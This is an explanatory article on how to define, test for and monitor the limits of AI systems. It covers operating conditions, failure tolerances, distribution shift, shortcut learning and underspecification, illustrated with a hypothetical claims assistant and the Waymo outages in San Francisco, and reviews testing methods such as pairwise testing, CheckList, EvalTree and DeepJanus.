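# How to find, monitor and report the limits of an AI system

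## What counts as a limit, and why models fail in unfamiliar conditions

A limit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a condition beyond which its failure rate exceeds a stated tolerance, the highest failure rate that the people responsible for a given use will accept. Work on limits includes stating where a system should operate, searching for cases it gets wrong, measuring how often they occur, watching for changes after release, and reporting the findings to people who rely on the system. This work applies to narrow predictive models, such as a program that reads X-rays; to language models, which generate text; and to agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a series of actions.

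The model is the trained network, and the system is that model together with its prompts, tools, filters and human checks. The two can have different limits. For example, a human reviewer may catch the model's errors, and a broken tool can lead to bad results even when the model is sound. Often one company, the developer, trains the model, and another, the deployer, builds and runs a system that uses it.

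Whether a failure rate is acceptable depends on what the system is for. A translation program that mangles one sentence in fifty may be good enough for reading foreign news but not for drug labels. Testers also have to set the acceptable rate before the test, because anyone who has already seen a score can choose a threshold that it passes. Under the scheme in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), testers set minimum acceptable results before the first run and report each measure separately, without combining them into a single score.

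### An insurance assistant in storm season

A hypothetical example shows how a system can cross a limit without changing. An insurer deploys an assistant that decides claims, and it will tolerate errors on 2% of them. Testers judge each decision against the ground truth, or correct answer, which here is the decision an experienced claims handler reaches after a full review. A decision that differs from the ground truth is an error. In a test of 2,000 claims, the assistant makes errors on 25, or 1.25%, and passes.

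In the test, the assistant gets 19 of 1,900 ordinary claims wrong (1%) and 6 of 100 flood claims wrong (6%). Flood claims are a slice, a subset of cases that share a feature, and they make up 5% of the test. When they rise to 40% of claims in storm season, the overall error rate becomes 0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 6% = 3.0%, well over the tolerance.

With these rates, the overall error rate is 1% plus 5 percentage points times the flood share, so it reaches the 2% limit when floods make up a fifth of all claims. That fifth is the assistant's limit, but it is a rough estimate because the flood error rate is based on only six errors. If the true rate were 3%, floods could grow to half of all claims, and if it were 11%, only to a tenth. A tolerance is incomplete unless it is clear whether it applies to every slice or only to the total. If the insurer had applied its tolerance to every slice, the assistant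 would have failed on floods before it was deployed.

### Too hard, unfamiliar or unreliable

A high failure rate can have several causes, each requiring a different fix. The task may be too hard for the model, the input may be unlike anything in its training data, or the model may be able to do the task but not reliably.

Some tasks are too hard for any AI system, while others are too hard only for some models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of decrypting a coded message, which is too computationally complex for even the best model. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3, an open language model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and reliably counted one. V3 might have failed because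 the question was unfamiliar, but R1 probably had similar training data, so Kalai and colleagues attribute the mistake more to V3 being a poor model for the task. One obstacle is that such models receive text in chunks (D/EEP/SEE/K) rather than letters.

A model can also fail because its input is unlike anything in its training data. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, gives the example of a model that will be inaccurate in the cold because it has no training data from below-freezing weather. Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), proves that no training method can rule out such failures. Suppose the training data contain nothing from some region of inputs that the system will receive in use. Imagine two worlds with the same training data but opposite right answers in that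 region. Training produces the same model in both worlds, so the model fails in that region in at least one of them. A model trained without cold-weather data works in the cold only if some assumption happens to hold, for instance that frost changes how a vehicle looks but not which features identify it.

The remaining explanation is inconsistency. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures this as outcome consistency, which is whether an agent always succeeds or always fails on repeated attempts at the same task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) studies agents that operate a computer and examines three possible sources of variation: randomness in the model and its surroundings, ambiguous instructions, and plans that differ from run to run. Its main measure estimates the chance that *k* runs of a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. Suppose two agents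 each succeed in 90% of runs, but agent A fails every run of one task in ten and no runs of the others, while agent B fails one run in ten on every task. Over five runs, A still scores 90% on this measure, while B scores 0.9⁵, or about 59%, if its runs are independent. A deployer can keep A away from the tasks it always fails, but can't do the same with B, because B can fail on any task.

To show that a model can do a task some of the time, a tester needs to see more correct runs than chance would produce. Varied answers alone are not enough, because the model may be guessing. When asked for Kalai's birthday three times, DeepSeek-V3 guessed three different dates, all wrong.

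### What can change between test and use

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. If *x* is the input and *y* is the right answer, P(*x*) describes how often each kind of input occurs, and P(*y*|*x*) describes how likely each answer is to be right for a given input. Multiplying them gives the distribution of cases, P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*)P(*y*|*x*), which also equals P(*y*)P(*x*|*y*). The usual kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes. The formulas below follow *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a thesis, and Zhao; the insurance cases are made up.

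| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | In the claims example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(*x*) | P(*y*\|*x*) | A new phone form makes claims shorter; the right decision on any given claim is as before |
| Label shift | P(*y*) | P(*x*\|*y*) | Fraud becomes more common; fraudulent claims look as they always did |
| Concept shift | P(*y*\|*x*) | Nothing need stay the same | The insurer rewrites its policy and no longer covers burst pipes |
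| Subpopulation shift | The weights in Σ αᵢPᵢ(*x*, *y*), from αᵢ to βᵢ | Pᵢ(*x*, *y*) within each group | Floods go from 5% to 40% of claims |

Zhao splits the error rate in use into the error rate under the old distribution and the error added by the shift. The insurer's 3.0% error rate is 1.25% under the old distribution plus 1.75 points from the shift. A test on the old mix of claims can measure only the 1.25%.

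These kinds of shift overlap. Storm season is both a subpopulation shift and a covariate shift, since flood claims become more common while the right decision on each stays the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that the standard definitions of covariate and label shift can also both fit a single case. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), the two cannot be told apart from data alone. If suspicious-looking claims become more frequent, for example, each is as likely to be fraudulent as before under covariate shift, but more likely under label shift. Somebody has to investigate a sample of the new claims to find out which shift has occurred, and until then either name is only a hypothesis about what has stayed the same.

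Many shifts are slow. The National Academies mention dirt building up on sensors and landscapes changing in satellite images, and add that updating a sensor's software can also shift the data. Drift is a shift, or a loss of performance, that develops over time after release.

For an agent, *x* and *y* leave too much out, because its own actions affect what it meets next. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn by trial and reward. It separates five things that can change: the starting situation, what the agent observes, how the system carries out its chosen actions, how the environment responds, and how the reward works. It also distinguishes changes between training and use from changes in the middle of the work. In its experiments in small grid worlds, the ranking of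 three learning methods depended on which part had changed. Tests therefore support a claim that an agent is "robust to distribution shift" only for the changes they included.

### Shortcuts

Models often learn a rule that fits the training data just as well as the one their developers intended but is more likely to fail on unfamiliar inputs. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) is the standard account of this problem and brings together failures that researchers had studied under older names such as dataset bias. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ systematically.

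In one demonstration, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star is at the top right or bottom left, and every moon is at the top left or bottom right. The network sorts new pictures with this layout easily. When the experimenters break the link between location and shape, it does no better than random guessing, because it had learned where the objects were. At least three rules fit the training pictures: go by shape, go by location, or count the white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Nothing in the pictures indicates that the experimenters wanted the network to use shape. Ordinary testing cannot expose the mistake, because developers split their data at random into training and test sets, so any accidental pattern in one is also in the other.

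The same thing happens outside the laboratory. Geirhos and colleagues describe a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there. Adding more data of the same kind does little to fix this, because very large datasets also contain accidental patterns.

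### Underspecification

The training process may not determine which rule a model learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, identified this as a cause of failure distinct from the shortcuts an individual model learns. A training process is underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out test data, and those models may behave differently in other conditions.

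To show this, the researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, with the same data and code. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the chance choices made during training. They performed almost identically on the standard test, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The standard scores showed no clear correlation with the scores on corrupted images, so nobody could have used them to pick the better copies in advance.

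The medical case is closer to real use. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera that was not in the training data. The copies differed more on the new camera than on the standard test. The stated confidence of two copies matched their actual success about equally well on the four familiar cameras, but one copy's confidence was less accurate than the other's on the new camera.

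How much of this carries over to current models is uncertain. The study dates from 2020, and its results suggest that scale helps only in part. Copies of a larger classifier, trained on far more data, averaged 55.5% on the pixelated images and differed less there (by 0.8 points) than the small model's copies did, but they differed more on low-contrast images (1.9 points against 0.8). The team also found the effect in BERT, a language model of the period. It does seem safe to conclude that a test result applies only to the particular trained model tested. A developer who runs the same training again gets a model with the same headline score but possibly different limits.

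Retraining a model several times also helps explain why it fails on new data. If every copy fails in the same way, something in the training data probably misled them all. Disagreement between the copies means that the training did not determine how the model would handle the new data. Few people outside the developer could afford to run this test on a large language model.

### When to test

Limits can appear at any point in a system's life, so testing has to happen at five stages:

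- **Training**: the developer tests successive versions of the model as it learns.
- **Release**: the developer decides whether to make the model available, and with what warnings.
- **Integration**: the deployer connects the model to its own prompts, tools and human checks, and tests the whole system on its own cases.
- **Use**: the deployer watches for drift and for new kinds of case.
- **Update**: whoever changes the model, a prompt or a tool tests again.

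The insurer could have found its flood problem at integration, because it already had the hundred flood claims. It could have found the change in the mix of claims only once the system was in use.

### "Out-of-distribution" and language models

Engineers call an input out-of-distribution when it comes from conditions that differ from those that produced the training data. For the stars and moons, anyone can say exactly which inputs those are. But hardly anyone outside the developer of a large language model knows what its training data contain, and the data are so vast and mixed that even full access would not show exactly which inputs fall outside them. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, argues that the older method of testing on categories missing from the training set fails when nobody can verify that a category is missing.

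Researchers who need a sharp boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs have to build one. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small language model from scratch on simple machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, then put typos into a chosen share of the words. The typos were therefore almost certainly new to the model. Nobody can create this boundary for a commercial model that has already been trained. Its good score on a supposedly unfamiliar test may just mean, as Zhao warns, that the test resembles something in the training data.

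Language models still have this problem. According to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), their performance can degrade abruptly when the text moves to another language or to highly specialised jargon. Concept shift also affects them, for example when a word that used to express disapproval becomes slang for praise. Zhao counts the prompt format and the scoring method as parts of the distribution, so these can shift as well as the input.

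A deployer can instead ask a question that is easier to answer, which is whether the input resembles the cases on which somebody has tested the system. The answer helps determine the operating conditions, meaning the inputs, users, tools and surroundings for which the deployer approves the system. The insurer knows how many flood claims were in its own test, but it cannot find out whether the training data for the model behind its assistant included any.

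## Stating where the system is meant to work

Before anyone tests a system, its deployer needs to write down the operating conditions, including the languages the system will accept and how long a task can run. The document should also define failure, set a tolerance for each kind of failure, and state what the system must do when a condition no longer holds. Otherwise a tester who sees the insurance assistant mishandle a scanned letter in Polish can't tell whether that is a defect or a case nobody promised to cover.

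### The operational design domain

The most developed method comes from self-driving cars, for which engineers specify an operational design domain (ODD). SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary of driving automation, defines an ODD as the conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". According to BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), these include limits on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Another standard, ISO 34503, supplies a format that arranges the conditions in a hierarchy, with scenery (such as road type), environment (such as rain) and moving things (such as traffic) at the top and finer distinctions below.

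The ODD determines which tests a car needs. ASAM, a standards body, compares a slow shuttle on fixed city routes, which has to cope with pedestrians and cyclists, to a motorway system that drives only in dry conditions. Hawkins's *Defining the operating environment* says the maker then has to show that the car drives safely within the stated conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. It suggests starting with a coarse description and adding detail only where it affects the car, because a very detailed ODD becomes unmanageable.

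Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) covers the company's driverless taxis in California. Within a mapped area, it includes roads of every type and speed limit, at all hours and in all rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation when snow or ice has built up widely on the road. A car that meets conditions outside its current settings should be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", which in J3016 means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

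Such a broad statement leaves testers to find many of the system's limits. In November 2026 Waymo paused its San Francisco service after cars got stuck on flooded streets, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). The statement includes all rain but does not mention standing water. It lets Waymo restrict its cars in certain weather, so the pause was consistent with it. However, Waymo paused the service only after cars had blocked the streets.

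An ODD also doesn't define failure or set a tolerance, so the deployer has to do both. One overall tolerance is rarely enough. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, point out that a system with 99% accuracy may have severe faults among the other 1%. They compare a car that misidentifies a can on the street with one that misidentifies a pedestrian. Similarly, the tolerance for driving past a stopped school bus, the fault behind one Waymo recall, needs to be much lower than the tolerance for waiting too long at a junction.

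### Known and unknown scenarios

A car can be dangerous even when every part works as designed, for instance if its camera can't pick out a grey lorry against a grey sky. ISO 21448, the standard for such hazards, sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether engineers know about them and whether the car handles them safely. Testing and redesign are meant to shrink the two unsafe areas, known and unknown, until the remaining risk is acceptable.

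Engineers can shrink the known unsafe area by improving the car or by removing dangerous scenarios from its ODD. To shrink the unknown unsafe area, they have to search for such scenarios, for example with long drives on public roads or randomly varied simulations. Each one they find moves into the known area. Nobody can directly measure how many remain. Testers can only track how often new ones turn up, and a falling rate is reassuring only about the conditions they have searched.

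Sometimes a regulator removes a scenario from those in which a system may operate. In November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after three of them drove into a construction zone (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). Similar incidents had occurred in May. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo's statement of where its cars were meant to work had listed freeways as a single item, with no separate entry for freeways where people were working.

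### Conditions in combination

A system may handle each condition on a list well but fail when two occur together, and the list can hide this. The insurance assistant might read Spanish claims accurately and flood claims tolerably, yet misread Spanish words for types of water damage. Testing every combination is usually impossible. Ten conditions with three possible values each produce 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations.

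Software engineers have long used a compromise called pairwise testing, the simplest form of combinatorial coverage. It uses a small set of tests in which every value of each condition appears at least once with every value of every other condition. Ten conditions with three values each require fewer than twenty tests. In the hypothetical table below, nine tests cover every pair of values for four conditions of the claims assistant, which have 81 combinations in all.

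| Test | Claim | Language | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fire | English | Typed form | Short |
| 2 | Fire | Spanish | Phone photo | Medium |
| 3 | Fire | Polish | Scanned letter | Long |
| 4 | Theft | English | Phone photo | Long |
| 5 | Theft | Spanish | Scanned letter | Short |
| 6 | Theft | Polish | Typed form | Medium |
| 7 | Flood | English | Scanned letter | Medium |
| 8 | Flood | Spanish | Typed form | Long |
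| 9 | Flood | Polish | Phone photo | Short |

These nine tests cover all 54 pairs of values that the four conditions give. If the tester had instead started with a short, typed fire claim in English and changed one condition at a time, that would also have taken nine tests, but they would have covered only 30 pairs and never included a flood claim in Spanish.

Pairwise testing still misses some combinations of three. The table covers 36 of the 108 possible triples and leaves out, for example, a Spanish flood claim sent as a phone photo. Each row also needs many claims, because a model may fail on only some claims of the same kind, whereas a fault in ordinary software often shows up every time. With 100 claims per row, every pair is tested on 100 claims. The average error rate across the table doesn't estimate the error rate in use, because customers don't send equal numbers of each kind of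 claim.

The method also cannot combine conditions that nobody has listed. Hawkins warns that no one who has published a list of driving conditions would claim it is complete. But he cites one by Koopman and Fratrik that goes beyond roads and weather to include means of communication and the likely frequency of rare events, both of which mattered in San Francisco in December 2025.

### The San Francisco power cut

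On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat dark signals as four-way stops, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant, a person at another site, to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities regulator that the first signals went dark at about noon and that there were no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation began to far exceed their usual volume. Replies slowed, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

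Waymo had therefore foreseen the condition, but not how many cars would need help at once. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), which the company published days after the outage, says the confirmation checks dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. Waymo was now "refining them to match our current scale". Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so a test of one car at one dark junction would probably have gone well.

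Suppose *N* cars each send *r* requests a minute, and *m* remote assistants each take *s* minutes to answer one. The scale problem begins when *N* × *r* × *s* is greater than *m*, because cars then start to queue for help. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026 that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants. If all 70 were available and each request took a minute (an invented figure), they could handle 800 cars that each asked for help every twenty minutes, or 40 requests a minute. If the cars asked every ten minutes, the assistants would get 80 requests a minute and a queue would form. A power cut raises *r* for every car in the area at the same time, so planning for the average day gives little protection.

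Outsiders can't put real numbers into this formula. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars or how long stalled cars had obstructed traffic, according to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA. The legal scholar Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, called the road conditions unusual "but still foreseeable" and suggested that poor management of the queue could have made delays worse than a staff shortage alone would. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

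Waymo reported 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. SFCTA's figure of "over 1500" stalled robotaxis appears to count stops rather than cars, since some cars stopped more than once. Some stops had causes other than dark signals, such as congestion, so dividing 1,593 by the number of dark signals would not give a failure rate.

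More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA found that stalled cars still delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Stopping to request help when uncertain may be sensible for one car, but it can close a street when many cars do it. Smith wants J3016 to set a minimum standard for a minimal risk condition. Smith also doubts that a car paused in an active lane, where a human driver would not stop, meets the requirements for full self-driving.

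Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that its cars make fewer requests. These changes address power cuts, but ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that dozens of its cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026, and that some ran out of charge. The public ODD that Waymo filed in August 2026 has changed only in geography since March 2025. It mentions neither dead signals nor the supply of remote assistants, though Waymo may set limits on these internally.

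### When the model has no fixed domain

The driving method is easy to apply to an AI system with one task. The Alan Turing Institute's *Safety Envelope Testing*, for example, applies it to trading algorithms in volatile markets and to medical diagnosis. The method is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model. People use the same model to translate letters, write code and talk through a divorce, so its developer may object that nobody can list its operating conditions in advance.

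In driving, the counterpart is the "level 5" car, which could drive itself anywhere. According to iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, which gives the scope of ISO 34503, such a car has an unlimited operational design domain (ODD). An unlimited ODD is the most demanding claim a maker can make, because it puts every failure in scope. A developer who declines to state a domain has not shown that the model works everywhere.

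One way to set the scope is by task. A developer might report how well the model summarises English contracts of up to fifty pages, which testers can check directly. But users will keep inventing tasks that are not on the list, and the same task can carry different stakes. For example, a student can tolerate a missed clause that would ruin a house purchase.

Defining a system's scope by its use, such as deciding small home-insurance claims, specifies the stakes as well as the task, which makes it possible to decide how much error to tolerate. However, a good result for one use is only weak evidence that the system will work for another, and no developer can test every use its customers will think of.

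A developer can also set the scope by severity of harm. This means listing outcomes that must not happen in any task, such as practical help with building a weapon, and testing for them across all tasks. This approach best suits a general model, but it doesn't cover ordinary reliability. A model could pass every such test and still get one insurance claim in ten wrong. Severity also often depends on use, which is why Rostamzadeh and colleagues advise testers to assign it with the deployment context in mind. For example, a wrong drug dose does much more harm on a hospital ward than in a novel.

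The remaining option is to let the deployer define the scope, since the deployer knows the users and the stakes. But the deployer rarely knows what was in the training data, may not hear about changes to the model, and may have nobody qualified to test it. A fault that affects a hundred deployers can look like an isolated accident to each of them.

The objection is sound for a model but much weaker for a system, because somebody has chosen what the system is for. The developer could test for severe harms and publish results by task, while each deployer writes a full statement for its own use of the model. This does not solve the problem for an open-ended chatbot that a developer offers directly to the public, because the developer is also the deployer and no single tolerance for ordinary errors suits everything people ask.

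### A statement for the claims assistant

The insurer in the hypothetical example has an easier job. Its statement might look like this:

| Item | Condition |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Fire, theft and flood claims of up to $5,000 on home policies, as typed forms, phone photos or scanned letters; floods make up no more than 10% of the past week's claims |
| Users | Policyholders claiming for themselves |
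| Languages | English, Spanish and Polish |
| Tools | The assistant can read the customer's policy and order a payment within the $5,000 limit |
| Surroundings | Same model, prompts and policy wording as in the test; policy database online; enough handlers to review every referral within one working day |
| Length of task | Up to 50 pages and 20 uses of a tool |
| Failure | A decision that differs from an experienced handler's after a full review, or the release of another customer's data |
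| Tolerance | Wrong decisions on 2% of all claims, including wrongful refusals on no more than 0.5%; data releases on 1 in 100,000 |
| Outside the conditions | The assistant makes no decision, sends the claim to a handler with the reason, and tells the customer |

The 10% cap on floods is the most cautious earlier estimate of the assistant's limit. The error tolerance applies to all claims together, so flood customers may still face errors at three times the tolerated rate. An insurer unwilling to accept this would send every flood claim to a handler from the start.

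The test of 2,000 claims is far too small to check a tolerance of 1 in 100,000 for data releases. The insurer needs another kind of evidence for that, such as access controls that prevent the assistant from opening anyone else's file.

The insurer also has to check that its fallback could handle the claims from a storm. Suppose it normally receives 500 claims a day, of which 25 are for floods. If the other 475 continue as usual and floods rise to 40% of the total, there will be about 317 flood claims a day. All of them will go to handlers because the cap has been passed. If the handlers can review 80 a day, the backlog will grow by 237 claims daily. The insurer needs to arrange extra handlers before storm season or warn customers that they will have to wait.

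## Searching for the cases it gets wrong

Once a deployer has stated the operating conditions, testers can look for failures under those conditions. They can estimate how often the system fails by drawing cases at random from those it will handle and counting the errors. They can also search for kinds of failure that nobody knew about by choosing cases that seem likely to go wrong, studying the ones that do, and looking for more like them.

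Random samples are poor at finding rare failures. If one claim in 1,000 triggers a particular fault in the insurance assistant, a random test of 2,000 claims has about a 14% chance of missing it completely. On average the test would contain two such errors, too few for anyone to notice a pattern. Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue that the habit of reporting average accuracy discourages researchers from looking for rare but severe failures.

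### Why a search gives no failure rate

Suppose a tester spends a week trying 200 claims on the claims assistant and finds 60 wrong decisions. She picked claims that looked troublesome, so 30% is not an estimate of the assistant's overall error rate. A more skilful tester might find 120 errors in 200 claims with the same assistant.

The failure rate in use is Σ P(*x*)*f*(*x*), where P(*x*) is how often case *x* occurs and *f*(*x*) is 1 if the system fails on it and 0 if it does not. The tester draws cases from a different distribution, Q(*x*), so her share of failures is Σ Q(*x*)*f*(*x*). She could correct for this by weighting each case by P(*x*)/Q(*x*), but only if she knew both distributions and every case that occurs in use could be selected. In a search, each choice depends on what has already failed, and many cases have no chance of being selected. A search that finds no failures therefore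 puts no upper bound on the failure rate.

A search can still refute a claim that the system never does something, because one valid failure is enough. If the search finds a new kind of failure, the tester can draw a fresh random sample of similar cases, run each one repeatedly, and estimate the failure rate with a confidence interval.

### Tests written from required behaviour

One way to start is to list what the system must be able to do. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted this idea from software engineering in a method called CheckList. The tester draws a grid whose rows are capabilities the task requires, such as coping with negation, typos, names or the order of events, and whose columns are three kinds of test. The claims examples below are invented.

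| Kind of test | What the tester does | Judging the sentiment of a text | Deciding claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Writes simple cases with known answers | "The food is not poor" should not count as negative | A claim for an item the policy excludes should fail |
| Invariance | Makes a change that should not alter the answer | Swap one city for another | Change the policyholder's name |
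| Directional expectation | Makes a change that should move the answer one way, if at all | Adding "You are lame" should not make the text more positive | Removing the receipt should not make payment more likely |

Invariance and directional tests compare two outputs of the same system and need no ground truth, so the insurer could run them on thousands of claims that no handler has reviewed. For the simple cases, CheckList uses templates such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}". A language model suggests words for the blanks, and a program generates every combination.

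Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which failed 100%, 90.4% and 100% of the time, respectively, on sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". They also tested BERT, which had scored 91.5% on the sentences containing negation in its ordinary validation data but failed 84.8% of the tests like the one about the plane. A tester who had checked only those validation sentences would have missed the problem. Current models probably handle these sentences easily, but the grid can be used on any model because it requires only inputs and outputs.

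This kind of testing mainly takes people's time. The Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service spent about five hours on CheckList, thought of roughly 30 tests and ran about 20. They found many faults they had not known about, even though customers had been reporting bugs in the product for years. In a separate study, 18 people each had two hours to test a model that spots duplicate questions. Those without guidance found an average of 2.2 bugs worth fixing. Those given the list of capabilities found 5.5, and those who also had the templates found 6.2. These averages are rough because each group had only six people, but most of the gain seems to have come from the list rather than the templates.

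The method fails when the tester's expectation is wrong. BERT failed 94.6% of one set of tests on neutral sentences, but its training data had only positive and negative labels. In insurance, a tester might expect a change of address not to affect a claim, but it matters if the new address is on a flood plain. Passing also means little if the tests are easy. The commercial services correctly treated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, and Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the services were not unfair enough to fail such a simple check.

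### Grouping the errors

A tester who already has results from a large test can look for patterns in them instead. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, describe a tool that does this automatically. It builds a tree of skills in four steps:

1. A language model reads each question with its solution and describes the skill needed, leaving out the details of the question.
2. Another model converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar skills have similar numbers.
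3. A clustering algorithm divides the questions into between two and ten groups, then divides each group again, and continues down towards single questions.
4. A language model names each group by summarising the skills below it.

The tool then works down from the top, running a statistical test on each group to check whether the model's accuracy is significantly below a threshold the tester has set. It reports a group only if accuracy is also below the threshold in all the group's larger subgroups. Without this rule, it might report "algebra" when the model is bad only at abstract algebra.

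On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions on counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those on analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry. Nobody has a list of a real model's true weaknesses, so Zeng and colleagues also planted ten weaknesses in made-up results to see which tools would recover them. EvalTree did better than two rivals for most report lengths. To find 20 weaknesses on MATH, the rivals used about 8 and 20 times as much paid language-model time as EvalTree.

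Some of the groups the tool reports will be flukes, because it tests every group without correcting for the number of tests. If 200 groups all had accuracy exactly at the threshold, a test with a 5% error rate could flag as many as ten of them by chance. Zeng and colleagues suggest allowing for this when choosing the threshold. Checking each flagged group on fresh cases is a stronger safeguard.

The grading may also be at fault. When Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on a group of requests about communication in sensitive contexts. Many of the requests were toxic, and GPT-4 appeared weak because it had refused to help, while voters tended to prefer models that complied.

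Grouping by topic does not explain why a model fails. *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues, 2025) sorted the mistakes of five models by the misconception behind them and found 51 that recurred. Sorting this way takes more reading than grouping by topic, but a tester who knows the misconception can predict which other questions will trigger it.

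### Gaps in the tests themselves

No tool can group errors on questions that weren't in the test. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) look for weak spots in a model and gaps in its tests at the same time. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features. Each feature has a label describing the concept it seems to represent, such as "Historical date and time period formatting".

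For every test item *i*, the method records how active each concept *c* is, *s*(*c*, *i*), averaged over the length of the text. If *m*(*i*) is the model's mark on the item, from 0 to 1, its score on the concept is

Σ *m*(*i*)*s*(*c*, *i*) / Σ *s*(*c*, *i*).

A concept's score is the average mark across items, weighted by how active the concept is on each one. For example, if a "water damage" concept has an activity of 0.8 on a claim the assistant got wrong (marked 0) and 0.2 on one it got right (marked 1), the score is 0.2. To measure how well a test covers a concept, the method divides the concept's total activity by the average total for all concepts. A value of 1 is typical, and a value near 0 indicates a gap in the test's coverage.

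Bohacek and colleagues applied this to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on ten benchmarks. They found 314 concepts that were missing from all ten, including "The assistant needs to explain its limitations or capabilities". One of the model's lowest scores was for politely refusing inappropriate requests. They also examined SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark, and found that compilation and computer security were among its least covered concepts. None of the twelve software projects behind SWE-Bench is a compiler or a security tool.

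The method adds little computation compared with running the benchmarks, but it needs access to a model's internal activity, which the developers of most commercial models do not provide. Bohacek and colleagues found broadly similar themes for Llama when they used the activity and autoencoder of a different model, Gemma 2 2B, so a deployer might be able to use an open model as a stand-in.

A concept can score badly because it appears in the hardest questions, even if the model understands it well. Llama, which handles only text, did badly on a concept labelled as image contrast adjustment, but the concept turned out to be active on things like Photoshop scripts and tutorials. Many of the gaps are also irrelevant. A language model judged that 4.9% to 34.5% of Llama's concepts mattered, depending on the benchmark. The method also can't detect gaps in concepts that the autoencoder does not contain,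 so it misses anything the model has no notion of.

### Pairs on either side of the edge

Testers may know that a system is weak on some kind of input without knowing exactly where it starts to fail. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, search for that boundary with a tool called DeepJanus. It finds pairs of nearly identical inputs, one that the system handles correctly and one that it gets wrong. A set of such pairs, spread as widely as possible, traces what Riccio and Tonella call the frontier of behaviours.

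DeepJanus first needs a description of each input that it can adjust, such as a set of smooth curves for a handwritten digit or a series of points along the centre line for a simulated road. It starts from inputs called seeds and creates a population of pairs. It then makes a small change to a pair, such as moving one point of a curve, and runs the system on the result. One score rewards pairs that are close to the frontier. Another rewards pairs whose two members are similar to each other but unlike the pairs already found. The tool keeps the best pairs, replaces some of the worst with new ones, and repeats. Without the reward for variety, the search could keep returning to a single weak spot.

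The tester then asks whether the inputs at the frontier could occur in use. In Riccio and Tonella's examples, the fives that a poorly trained digit classifier misread were still obviously fives, while people would also struggle to read the ones that a well-trained classifier got wrong. For a network that keeps a simulated car in its lane, almost all the roads at the well-trained version's frontier violated American highway design guidelines, but the poorly trained version failed on many roads that an engineer might build.

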